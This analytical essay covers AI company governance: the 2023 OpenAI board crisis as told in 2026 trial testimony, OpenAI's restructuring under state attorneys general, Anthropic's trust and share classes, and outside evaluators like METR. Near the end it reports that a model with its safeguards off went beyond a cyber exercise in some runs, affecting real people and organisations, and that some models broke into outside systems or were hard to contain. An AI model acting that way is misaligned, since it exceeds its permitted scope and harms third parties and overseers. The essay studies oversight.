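In 2023 OpenAI had about 770 employees and ran its models on Microsoft's computers, and most of its value lay in its researchers' expertise. Its board had broad legal powers but no other source of these people and machines. If its staff and Microsoft withdrew, OpenAI would have much less left than Thames Water, which would still have its pipes if lenders refused to put in money.

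OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that surpasses people at most tasks) benefits humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, but the nonprofit's board stayed in charge. The directors had a duty to the mission and not to investors, whom OpenAI had warned to think of their money as something like a donation. Tasha McCauley, a director from 2018 to 2023, testified that the founders had structured OpenAI to resist pressure from investors (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). A simple majority of the board could dismiss the chief executive without approval from a court, shareholders or the government.

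In a 2024 podcast, Sam Altman agreed that the board had the legal ability to fire him but said that "in practice it didn't quite work". *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) quotes the remark from a clip that lawyers played in court.

Elon Musk, a co-founder who left OpenAI in 2018, sued the company, accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit mission. At the trial in Oakland in spring 2026, most of the main participants in the 2023 crisis testified about it under oath, in person or in recorded depositions. Their testimony is better evidence than the press accounts of 2023, which relied heavily on anonymous sources, but the witnesses had interests too. Altman and Microsoft were defendants, the former directors had a failed decision to defend, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, still held shares worth about $7 billion.

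### What the directors could find out

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling its board. Helen Toner, then a director, testified that she found out from screenshots on Twitter. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, by Robertson, Lopatto and Field, quotes her as saying that this did not surprise her because "I was used to the board not being very informed about things". Shivon Zilis, another director at the time and a close associate of Musk, testified that the whole board had complained about it. OpenAI regarded ChatGPT as a modest research preview and did not expect it to become so popular, which could be an innocent explanation for not telling the board.

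The other complaints are harder to explain that way. Heath's *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* reproduces parts of McCauley's deposition, in which she confirmed six reasons for the dismissal, three of which concerned safety reviews. By her account, Altman wrongly told the board that OpenAI's safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, failed to disclose a test of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without a joint safety review, and wrongly said that the legal department had exempted a later version from review. Toner said the board discovered Altman's ownership of OpenAI's startup fund only after another director, Adam D'Angelo, heard questions about the fund at a dinner. Altman told the court he had not been trying to deceive the board and felt bad about the "misunderstandings".

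The directors had no staff of their own to check what Altman told them, so their case against him had to come from the executives who worked for him. Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director himself, wrote a 52-page memo. In a 2025 deposition he said most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and that he had not checked several of the stories with the people involved. He sent the memo only to the three independent directors, as a disappearing email, because he thought Altman would otherwise find a way to end the discussions.

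To avoid depending on Altman for information, the board relied instead on Sutskever and Murati. Its position would be weak if either of them changed sides, and both did within four days.

### From the vote to Altman's return

On 16 November 2023, Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and D'Angelo signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive, according to Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. The board's other two members were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

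On Friday 17 November, the directors told Altman he was dismissed and announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned that evening. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he had no warning and could not get clear reasons from the directors afterwards, as Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports.

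According to press reports, investors were pressing for Altman's return by Saturday 18 November, and OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had told staff in a memo that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance or safety practices. Staff therefore had to guess at the reason, and had grounds to think it was trivial. Executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back. Sutskever testified that Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission.

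On Sunday 19 November the board talked to Altman about returning while it looked for someone else to run the company. Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between that evening and the next morning. Murati wrote that the directors were convinced of their decision and wanted a new chief executive that night. They chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Altman asked her whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter threatening to quit, so he knew about the threat before the board received it. She answered that it wouldn't matter because the directors "don't care if everyone quits".

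Around midnight Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft. Microsoft also offered a job to everyone at OpenAI.

The letter became public on Monday 20 November. Its signatories threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. According to Fortune (2023), which counted more than 500 names at that point, they also accused the board of giving no evidence of wrongdoing and of being willing to destroy the company. The press eventually counted about 747 of 770 staff, or 97 per cent. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the board's actions. That morning Murati told Microsoft's chief technology officer that they were close to getting the board to resign.

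Talks went on through Tuesday 21 November, and late that night, California time, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

The departing directors got some concessions. Altman and Brockman did not immediately get their board seats back, and Altman accepted an outside investigation. Altman told the court that the old board had fired him, rehired him and appointed its own successors, so on paper it had stayed in control throughout.

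Altman and Nadella discussed by text who should join the new board. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that he had objected to two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, but that OpenAI was free to ignore him. He also suggested candidates, including Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation. She joined the board in March 2024, when Altman also regained his seat.

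### Why the staff's threat was credible

Many employees liked Altman or resented the way the board had treated him. Many also stood to lose a lot of money, because the dismissal put a planned share sale in doubt. According to press reports, investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier in the year.

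While Microsoft was preparing to hire OpenAI's staff, Lightcap texted Altman and Nadella that paying employees for their shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's included, according to court exhibits reported by Heath. Even at the lower figure, employees had an average of more than $30 million each at stake, though their holdings were surely very unequal.

In the bargaining model, Microsoft's offer makes the employees' threat to leave credible by reducing W, their loss from leaving. Suppose their shares are worth 10 if the sale goes through and 4 if OpenAI survives under another chief executive. Accepting Altman's dismissal then costs them 6, which is S. If they all leave without such an offer, OpenAI collapses and the shares are worth nothing, so W is 10 and they lose more by leaving than by accepting the dismissal. But if Microsoft hires everyone at the same pay and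 makes up for the lost shares, W falls almost to zero, and they would rather leave.

Microsoft had publicly promised to match OpenAI's pay but had not committed to paying $25 billion. Some employees later told reporters that they had never wanted to work at Microsoft and had felt pressure from colleagues to sign, so some of the 747 signers were probably bluffing. The board could not tell how many, and the threat became more credible as it spread, because each expected departure made OpenAI's shares less valuable to anyone who stayed. Even an employee who did not want to work at Microsoft had reason to go if the others went.

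After a mass departure, Altman would also have gone on developing AGI at Microsoft, with much the same team and no nonprofit board above him. The stricter condition for such cases, (1 − q)G > qL, was very hard to meet. If G is 10 and q, the chance of a mass departure, is 90 per cent, L must be below about 1.1. Toner's reply to the executives suggests that she thought losing the company would harm the mission much less than they thought it would. But even a director who put L at zero would have gained little except some delay from moving Altman and his team to Microsoft.

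Microsoft had its own reasons for making the offer. Nadella told the court that it had taken on "a massive dependency on OpenAI", in which it had invested $13 billion. According to The American Bazaar, he feared that all the employees would leave, which he said would be "obviously bad for Microsoft". *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement and described the hiring plans as a contingency. His account is plausible, since hiring the researchers was the obvious way to keep them from Google or Musk. But the offer put the same pressure on the board whether or not he intended it to.

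OpenAI also needed Microsoft for computing power, and would still have needed it under a new chief executive. When the judge asked how much capital mattered to making AI powerful, Sutskever said it was "the difference between an ant and a cat".

### The approach to Anthropic

The directors looked for a substitute that weekend. They discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, under which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, but the talks ended almost at once. Sutskever confirmed the talks at trial and said he was "not excited" about them, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In his earlier deposition, he had described a call with Anthropic's leaders, who were enthusiastic but raised practical obstacles that he could not specify.

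Sutskever recalled that the other directors supported the idea much more than he did, Toner most of all. Toner publicly denied this, though not under oath, and also denied arranging the call, according to Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition*.

Anthropic was one of very few organisations whose staff could have run OpenAI's research, and several of its leaders had worked at OpenAI. But the board needed help within days, and merging two companies with different investors would normally take months. A merger would also have done nothing to keep OpenAI's staff from leaving, and they could well have been less willing to work for a competitor's managers than for Shear.

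### Did the board simply botch it?

Many people blame the board's incompetence. They argue that it gave no reasons, prepared no successor and consulted nobody, and that a competent board could have dismissed Altman and survived.

Much of the testimony supports this. Nadella called the affair "amateur city". Sutskever said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced, and that he had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, found that the old directors had acted without a full inquiry and without warning important stakeholders, and had not foreseen that the dismissal would destabilise the company. It also concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of these findings, and Zilis testified that the lack of a public account was her biggest concern about the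 episode.

The board had chosen Murati as the successor but failed to make sure that she would defend the decision, so the criticism about the successor is only half right. Toner testified that Murati was "strikingly unsupportive" and showed no interest in telling her team that her own complaints had contributed to the dismissal. Toner thought Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and didn't realize that the outcome depended on her.

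Murati testified that the board had not followed a process that could be trusted and that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". She described her complaints about Altman as "completely management related", so she may never have thought that they justified dismissing him. The directors apparently did not find out whether she thought so before they relied on her.

The board's silence is least convincing as an explanation for the behaviour of the best-informed people. Murati had supplied much of the evidence, and she told Altman by text that the directors had taken her through all their reasons, yet she was the first to sign the employees' letter. Sutskever signed too, although he had written the case for dismissal himself. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports his testimony that he did so to try to keep the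 company from being destroyed. CTech's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial* quotes him as saying, "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed". He had about $4 billion in vested shares at the time but testified that he was not worried about losing them. In 2026 he still described Altman's conduct as a bad way to pursue any grand goal, which suggests that he had changed his mind about the consequences of the dismissal but not about Altman.

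These are only two people, and both had more to lose than most. A safety researcher who had read about missed reviews might have refused to sign. The board's poor handling of the dismissal probably explains much of the anger, and perhaps why 97 per cent of staff signed instead of, say, 60. But losing 60 per cent would still have crippled OpenAI, and the board had nobody to replace them.

### What preparation could have changed

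The easiest improvement would have been for the board to give its reasons in writing on the first day. It could have described the safety reviews and the startup fund before Lightcap told staff that safety had nothing to do with the dismissal. This would have carried some legal risk and exposed Murati as a source. Because the memo was partly second-hand, the directors would also first have had to interview the people it named, any of whom could have told Altman.

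The directors could also have suspended Altman during an outside investigation instead of dismissing him. Suspension would have threatened the share sale less, so S would have been smaller, and the eventual settlement included an investigation anyway. But the board had barely enough votes to act. If one of the four had changed sides, the six directors would have split evenly. Sutskever testified that he had waited for a board whose majority was not obviously friendly to Altman, which happened only after several directors left.

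The directors had reason to think that a longer process might cost the board its majority before it reached a decision. Toner testified that in April 2023 Altman had proposed that D'Angelo leave the board over a conflict of interest, which she regarded as an excuse to remove an active director. Attempts to add a director with expertise in AI safety had ended in deadlock, and Sutskever himself had at one point supported removing Toner.

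The board could have prepared best by winning over Nadella. He wanted to keep the researchers together, and leaving them at OpenAI under Murati would have cost Microsoft far less than $25 billion. If he had believed they would stay together under her, he might have held back the offer that made it so easy for them to leave. A phone call an hour before the announcement would not have persuaded him. The board might have succeeded by speaking to him weeks earlier, but he worked closely with Altman and could have warned him.

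Waiting until employees had sold their shares would have helped the board less than it seems. Employees would have had less money depending on Altman's return, but also less to lose by walking out, so both S and W would have fallen.

Preparation also could not have removed the demand for OpenAI's researchers. On Monday 20 November, Murati asked Nadella for a public statement of support so that "we don't lose researchers to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, and Musk. Even if Microsoft had stayed neutral, its rivals would have hired many of the same people. But 700 employees would have found it harder to leave together, which might have given a new chief executive time to persuade some of them to stay.

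The board might have done better to act a year earlier, when ChatGPT came out. Microsoft had not yet agreed to invest $10 billion, and employees' shares were worth far less. Without dismissing anyone, the directors could have insisted on advance notice of major releases and hired a small staff to check what management told them. Few employees would have resigned over that, although Altman might still have resisted.

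## OpenAI's restructuring and Anthropic's trust

When Altman returned in November 2023, a nonprofit board still controlled OpenAI, which needed far more money than donors would give. In 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control and become a more ordinary for-profit business. This time the overseers were two state attorneys general, who did not need OpenAI's staff or Microsoft's computers to do their jobs.

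### What the attorneys general could do

American charities have to use their assets for their stated purpose, and state attorneys general enforce this. Kathy Jennings of Delaware had authority because OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that she represents the beneficiaries of such a charity, who in this case are "all of humanity". Rob Bonta of California had authority because his state's law also covers charities from elsewhere that do business or hold assets there. Both officials could object and ask a court to stop the conversion, but neither could withdraw a licence from OpenAI.

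Jennings opened her review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused them of "serious misconceptions", but by then OpenAI had already dropped its first plan. It announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control of a new *public benefit corporation*, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Jennings's office says the two attorneys general prompted this change. The office has an interest in taking credit, but OpenAI had little commercial reason to change course on its own.

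### Money with a deadline

OpenAI was in a hurry to restructure because half of a $40 billion investment led by SoftBank depended on it, and press reports put the deadline at the end of 2025. OpenAI also needed Microsoft's consent. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft gave up its position as exclusive cloud supplier, while OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

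The deadline gave the states bargaining power. OpenAI signed its agreement with California on 27 October, about nine weeks before the deadline. A lawsuit would almost certainly have lasted longer than that, so either state could have put up to $20 billion at risk just by filing one, unless SoftBank agreed to wait.

But the attorneys general also had reason to fear that outcome, because cutting OpenAI off from its investors would have hurt the charity they were protecting as well as the company. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, came out of the restructuring with a 26 per cent stake worth about $130 billion, so a 10 per cent fall in OpenAI's value would cost it about $13 billion.

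### Would OpenAI have left California?

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state resisted the restructuring. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave. After the deal, Altman wrote that he had told Bonta two weeks earlier that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if the state sued. So nobody is on record as making the threat, but Bonta could have learned of the possibility from the newspaper's report.

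A threat to move the headquarters out of California would have been weak anyway. Bonta would have kept his authority as long as OpenAI did business in the state, and the move would have meant asking hundreds of researchers to leave the San Francisco area, where rivals were eager to hire them.

Still, Bonta's office seems to have cared where OpenAI kept its headquarters. The first clause of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) covers the headquarters, and the preamble mentions thousands of jobs and over a billion dollars a year for the state's economy. Charity law gives an attorney general no reason to bargain over jobs. A local headquarters makes supervision easier, which is an innocent reason for the clause, but Bonta probably also didn't want to be the official who drove OpenAI away.

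Delaware had its own interest in keeping the company incorporated there, since taxes and fees from businesses incorporated in the state supply a large share of its budget. The Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025) praised the deal both for protecting the public and for its effect on Delaware's position in corporate governance.

### The October 2025 terms

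The main clauses of the California agreement are as follows. "The company" here means the new public benefit corporation.

| Clause | What OpenAI agreed | Qualification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The nonprofit and the company keep their headquarters in California | Subject to the mission and to the boards' duties under Delaware law |
| 2 | The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | Only while it holds a special class of shares, which its board may give up |
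| 7 | The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or, in most cases, create new voting shares | Same condition |
| 8 | The company's directors consider only the mission in safety and security matters | They may weigh profit in other matters |
| 9–11 | The nonprofit's safety committee has an "effective approval right" over safety matters and can halt a release even if it meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds | OpenAI can change the committee's authority if it gives the state notice |
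| 13 | The company gives the nonprofit staff, technology and support without charge | Only what the nonprofit reasonably needs, but its board decides in a dispute |
| 14 | Within a year, the safety committee's chair and at least one other nonprofit director stay off the company's board | The rest may sit on both boards |
| 18 | A committee of the nonprofit's board meets the attorney general twice a year, and senior company staff do so quarterly | |
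| 19 | The nonprofit gives 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker appointment rights or a move out of California | The state gets notice but no veto |
| 22 | The attorney general does not object to the restructuring | Only if OpenAI's information was accurate and complete |

Delaware secured much the same commitments. The California agreement sets no minimum for the foundation's stake, and the foundation's control does not depend on the stake's size. Investors could dilute the stake from 26 per cent to 5 per cent, and the foundation would still appoint every director.

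The power to halt a release, which is the milder sanction in the bargaining model, is the most useful item in the table. OpenAI's board in 2023 had few options between asking questions and dismissing Altman. Delaying one model harms staff and investors far less than losing the chief executive, so they have less reason to leave over it.

Clause 13 addresses the nonprofit's dependence on the company. To check an AI model, the nonprofit needs access to the model and people who understand it, but the company controls the model and employs those people. The agreement gives the nonprofit a contractual right to both and lets the nonprofit's board settle any dispute about what it needs. However, engineers lent by the company still depend on it for their careers, and a contract cannot make them stay if they want to leave.

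The overlap between the boards is the biggest weakness. A director who approved a launch at the company would have to reverse that position to oppose it at the nonprofit. Only two people have to be free of this conflict. One is Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. He may attend the company's board meetings and gets the same information as its directors. OpenAI's board had less access when ChatGPT was released, and learned of it from Twitter. In a 2025 interview with the Associated Press, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the committee has had no need to intervene or has been afraid to.

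The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen calling the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. The nonprofit did try once, in November 2023, and the result supports his doubts about how much power it had in practice.

### What the states gained and gave up

The states won major changes to the 2024 plan, under which the nonprofit would have lost control of the business. The nonprofit instead kept the right to choose the business's directors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition that had fought the conversion, counts 20 concessions and calls the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*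 (2025) reports that other critics considered the deal full of holes.

The states gave up quite a lot compared with OpenAI's old structure, which capped investors' returns and reserved everything above the cap for the nonprofit. The new structure removes the cap, so the nonprofit gets about a quarter of any gain, plus a right to more shares if OpenAI's value rises tenfold within 15 years. The mission also used to come before profit in everything the business did, and now it clearly does so only in safety and security. Directors may consider shareholders' interests when deciding, for example, whether to put advertising in a chatbot or what to charge hospitals.

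The attorneys general may have yielded because they feared the consequences of refusing, or they may simply have thought the revised deal was fair. They had professional advice, both offices had spent months on the deal, and a judge might have ruled against them. The concessions fit the second explanation, since officials who only wanted to avoid a fight could have settled for fewer. But the terms also cost investors little up front. The attorneys general asked for control rights and information, and let investors have the uncapped returns that SoftBank's money depended on. Overseers who could delay the money but did not want to lose it would probably have sought similar terms.

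An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement because its structure made a stock market listing difficult. The states would then face a similar choice, but without the 2025 deadline to help them. They could still refuse, because the California agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing.

In May 2026 the court dismissed Musk's lawsuit over whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. It found that he had sued too late and did not rule on the merits. The attorneys general were not parties, so they can still raise the question, and California expressly reserved its rights. California also sued OpenAI over a separate matter in November 2026, so the agreement has not stopped it from suing. But after Musk's defeat, enforcing the charity's purpose is mainly up to the two attorneys general, who have already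 said they do not object to the new structure.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic was a public benefit corporation from early on, and in 2023 it added a trust to choose some of its directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original design, in which the trust holds Class T shares, a special class with no economic value that lets the trustees elect a growing number of directors. Anthropic says the arrangements are meant to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

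There are five seats, and four people held them when Anthropic filed for its stock market listing in October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists them:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
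- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic's trustees look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees who cannot judge a safety dispute themselves have to rely on someone at Anthropic to explain it.

The trust has also been slow to use the power it has. Kingston, a business ethicist, notes that its appointees became a majority of the board only in April 2026. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and the trust had still not replaced him in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous loops (2026). This left six directors, three of them chosen by the trust, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. So for at least four months the trust had the power to appoint a majority of the board,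 but its appointees held only half of the filled seats. Nothing suggests that anyone planned this or that it changed the outcome of a vote, but the company was preparing the largest share offering in history at the time.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, says the trust can block important decisions. It seems to do so mainly through its directors. Anthropic must notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, and loops presumes the notice is meant to let the trust's directors stop them. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the filing, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. Unlike OpenAI's safety committee, the trustees have no stated power to halt a release themselves.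 If their directors would not halt it, the trustees would have to replace them.

### What the stock market listing changed

Before the listing, critics worried most about the investors. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' safety practices, warned that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust. Fortune reported on a Harvard Law paper that called Anthropic's model better than OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. The exact rule was hard to check because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement. By loops's reading, Anthropic's certificate of incorporation contained no investor override and barred anyone from converting the Class T stock without the trust's consent.

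Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the listing, sets out five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | What it controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, co-founders and others | 49.9% of votes on general matters |
| F | The seven co-founders, through one jointly owned company | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including directors the trust does not elect |
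| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | No votes unless the law requires them |

The prospectus warns buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". By Lichtenberg's share counts, the co-founders own about 10 per cent of the company, so their single Class F share gives them five times the voting power their stake otherwise would. The share disappears once fewer than three of them remain in the joint company for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, says the board would then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover.

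Outside investors can no longer easily remove the trust, but Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule it if the employees join them. An alliance like the one that defeated OpenAI's board would therefore have a legal way to defeat the trust, without anyone having to threaten to resign.

The listing also changed Anthropic's need for money. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the company expects to keep about $117 billion from the public offering and a simultaneous private sale. Unhappy shareholders can sell their shares to each other, but, like Vernon's mining company once it has dug the mine, they can't take that money back.

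However, Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and its cash before the listing at $131 billion. That cash and the new money together cover less than a third of the commitments, so customers or further investors have to supply the rest. If the trust's directors held back a major model, they would cut the income that pays for the computers. Anthropic also has more reason than before to avoid offending its suppliers. Google bought about $10 billion of shares and has a conditional agreement to provide $10 billion more. Broadcom, which bought about $1 billion of shares, supplies equipment and offers to finance Anthropic's payments for it. Neither has a vote that could remove the trust, but either could make Anthropic's expansion much harder.

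### Have these safeguards been tested?

Neither OpenAI's new structure nor Anthropic's trust has been through a public conflict in which the overseer stopped something management badly wanted. Sceptics give both little weight for this reason, but the absence of such a conflict is only weak evidence, because managers who expect a veto may never propose anything that would provoke one. The trust's vacant board seat is stronger evidence, because filling it required no confrontation.

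Anthropic's defenders can reply that public investors paid $83 a share knowing from the prospectus that they would have no control. This makes it harder for investors to claim in court that Anthropic misled them. It also suggests that a company can raise a huge sum without giving investors the power to dismiss its overseer. That is an achievement, because one of the main arguments for OpenAI's 2024 plan was the fear that this could not be done.

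But OpenAI's investors also knew the terms, and they still pressed for Altman's return in 2023. Investors who accept a veto in a prospectus are accepting a small chance that someone will use it. They may behave differently if its use makes the share price fall by a third. Anthropic's employees and founders would lose money too. At the offer price, each co-founder's shares were worth about $20 billion, though all seven have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their holdings.

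### Staff who doubt the models

Staff brought down OpenAI's board in 2023, but they could also protect an overseer. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). The models are reportedly far more powerful than the public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

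Suppose OpenAI's safety committee wants to halt a release. If G is 10 and L is 40, it should act only if it thinks the chance of a mass departure is below 25 per cent. In November 2023 that chance looked more like 90 per cent. But if employees also think the model is dangerous, they are unlikely to resign over a delay, so the chance might be 10 per cent, and the expected loss falls from 36 to 4. The committee and those employees would form a coalition in Emerson's sense, and management would have to consider who might leave if it overrode the committee.

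Staff can also supply information. Kolter's committee and Anthropic's trustees see what management reports to them, but the engineers who ran the tests know what management left out. Murati and Sutskever were such sources for OpenAI's board, but the board failed to keep their support.

Employees' votes could also matter at Anthropic. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders need the employees to overrule the trust, then employees who agree with the trustees can prevent this by withholding their votes.

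This is only partly reliable. Axios reported many doubters, but not a majority, and they disagree about what to do. A researcher who opposes releasing a model may still want to keep training it, which would help a committee that halts a launch but not one that tries to halt the research. Money is also a stronger reason to oppose a halt than it was in 2023, because Anthropic's shares now have a market price every day.

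Worried employees can also weaken an overseer by leaving. If the 200 most worried people in a company of 5,000 resign in protest, they may embarrass the company for a week, but the overseer loses its best sources, and the remaining employees are on average more willing to release the model. Those who join a rival may end up building the same thing there. They help an overseer more by staying and telling it what they know, which is safe only if the overseer can protect them from their managers.

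## Independent evaluators that rely on developers for access and staff

OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trustees get most of their information about a model from the company that built it. Outside evaluators can give a second opinion, but they depend on the same company for evidence. The best known is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. METR cannot stop a release or demand documents. It can penalize a developer only by publishing an unfavorable conclusion, and it often needs the developer's help to reach its conclusions.

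### What an evaluator needs

| Need | Who controls it | How evaluators get it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model before release | Developer | Voluntary agreements |
| A version without safeguards | Developer | Voluntary agreements |
| Internal records | Developer | A separate contract for each review; the European Commission and courts can sometimes compel them |
| Computing power to run the model | Developer | Free credits and higher usage limits |
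| People who understand the system | Mostly developers | Interviews by invitation, or hiring |
| Freedom to publish | Developer and evaluator | The contract says who may redact or veto |

Early access does little good if it is brief or shallow. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, using an API, the interface customers use to send requests to a model. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, so the tasks could not show the limits of its abilities. METR thought the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident answer would require more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

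Testers can't measure how well a model can hack if its safeguards make it refuse to attempt the exercise. Anthropic switched off the cyber safeguards on Mythos 5 for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the model then went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI had left internet access on, which was its normal practice then.

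Evaluators need computing power partly to do work that would otherwise require more staff. After some Claude models broke into outside systems during tests, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for similar cases, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. If METR's whole staff of about 35 people had read them instead, at ten minutes each, the job would have taken roughly 24 years. An evaluator working at this scale has to use AI for most of the reading, and the developer may supply that AI.

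### Four evaluators compared

The UK institute and METR have two government counterparts. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to a federal standards agency, and the EU AI Office is part of the European Commission. The figures below are the latest reasonably firm ones, though some are a year or two old.

| | METR | UK AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
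| Funding | Donations; about $71m in commitments in six months of 2026 | About £66m a year (2025) | $10m from Congress (2024) | The Commission's budget |
| Staff | About 35 (2026) | Over 100 technical staff (2025) | A small team | Over 125, many of them not technical (2025) |
| Basis for access | Contracts with developers | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | The EU AI Act |
| Can it compel access? | No | No | Not under those agreements | Yes, for models on the EU market |

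Only one of the four has clear power to compel access, and it has never been known for its technical staff. METR and the UK institute have the specialists but depend on developers to give them access. The UK institute cannot penalize a developer that grants access late. *Time* reported in 2025 that Google had given the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model to the public.

None of the four depends on developers for its budget, which puts them in a better position than WADA. METR refuses payment for its assessments, although it accepts free use of the models. The blogger SE Gyges still argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is not financially independent. The free use is worth a lot of money, and $10 million of METR's funding came from a RAND Corporation programme backed by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in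 Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the funders meant this money for METR, but concedes that this is unprovable.

The financial objection looks fairly weak now. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Its largest known investigation used about $400,000 of free credits, less than 1 per cent of that sum, so METR could have paid for them. However, donations cannot buy METR access to an unreleased model.

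Gyges makes a stronger point about staff ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would often have to withdraw from the audit.

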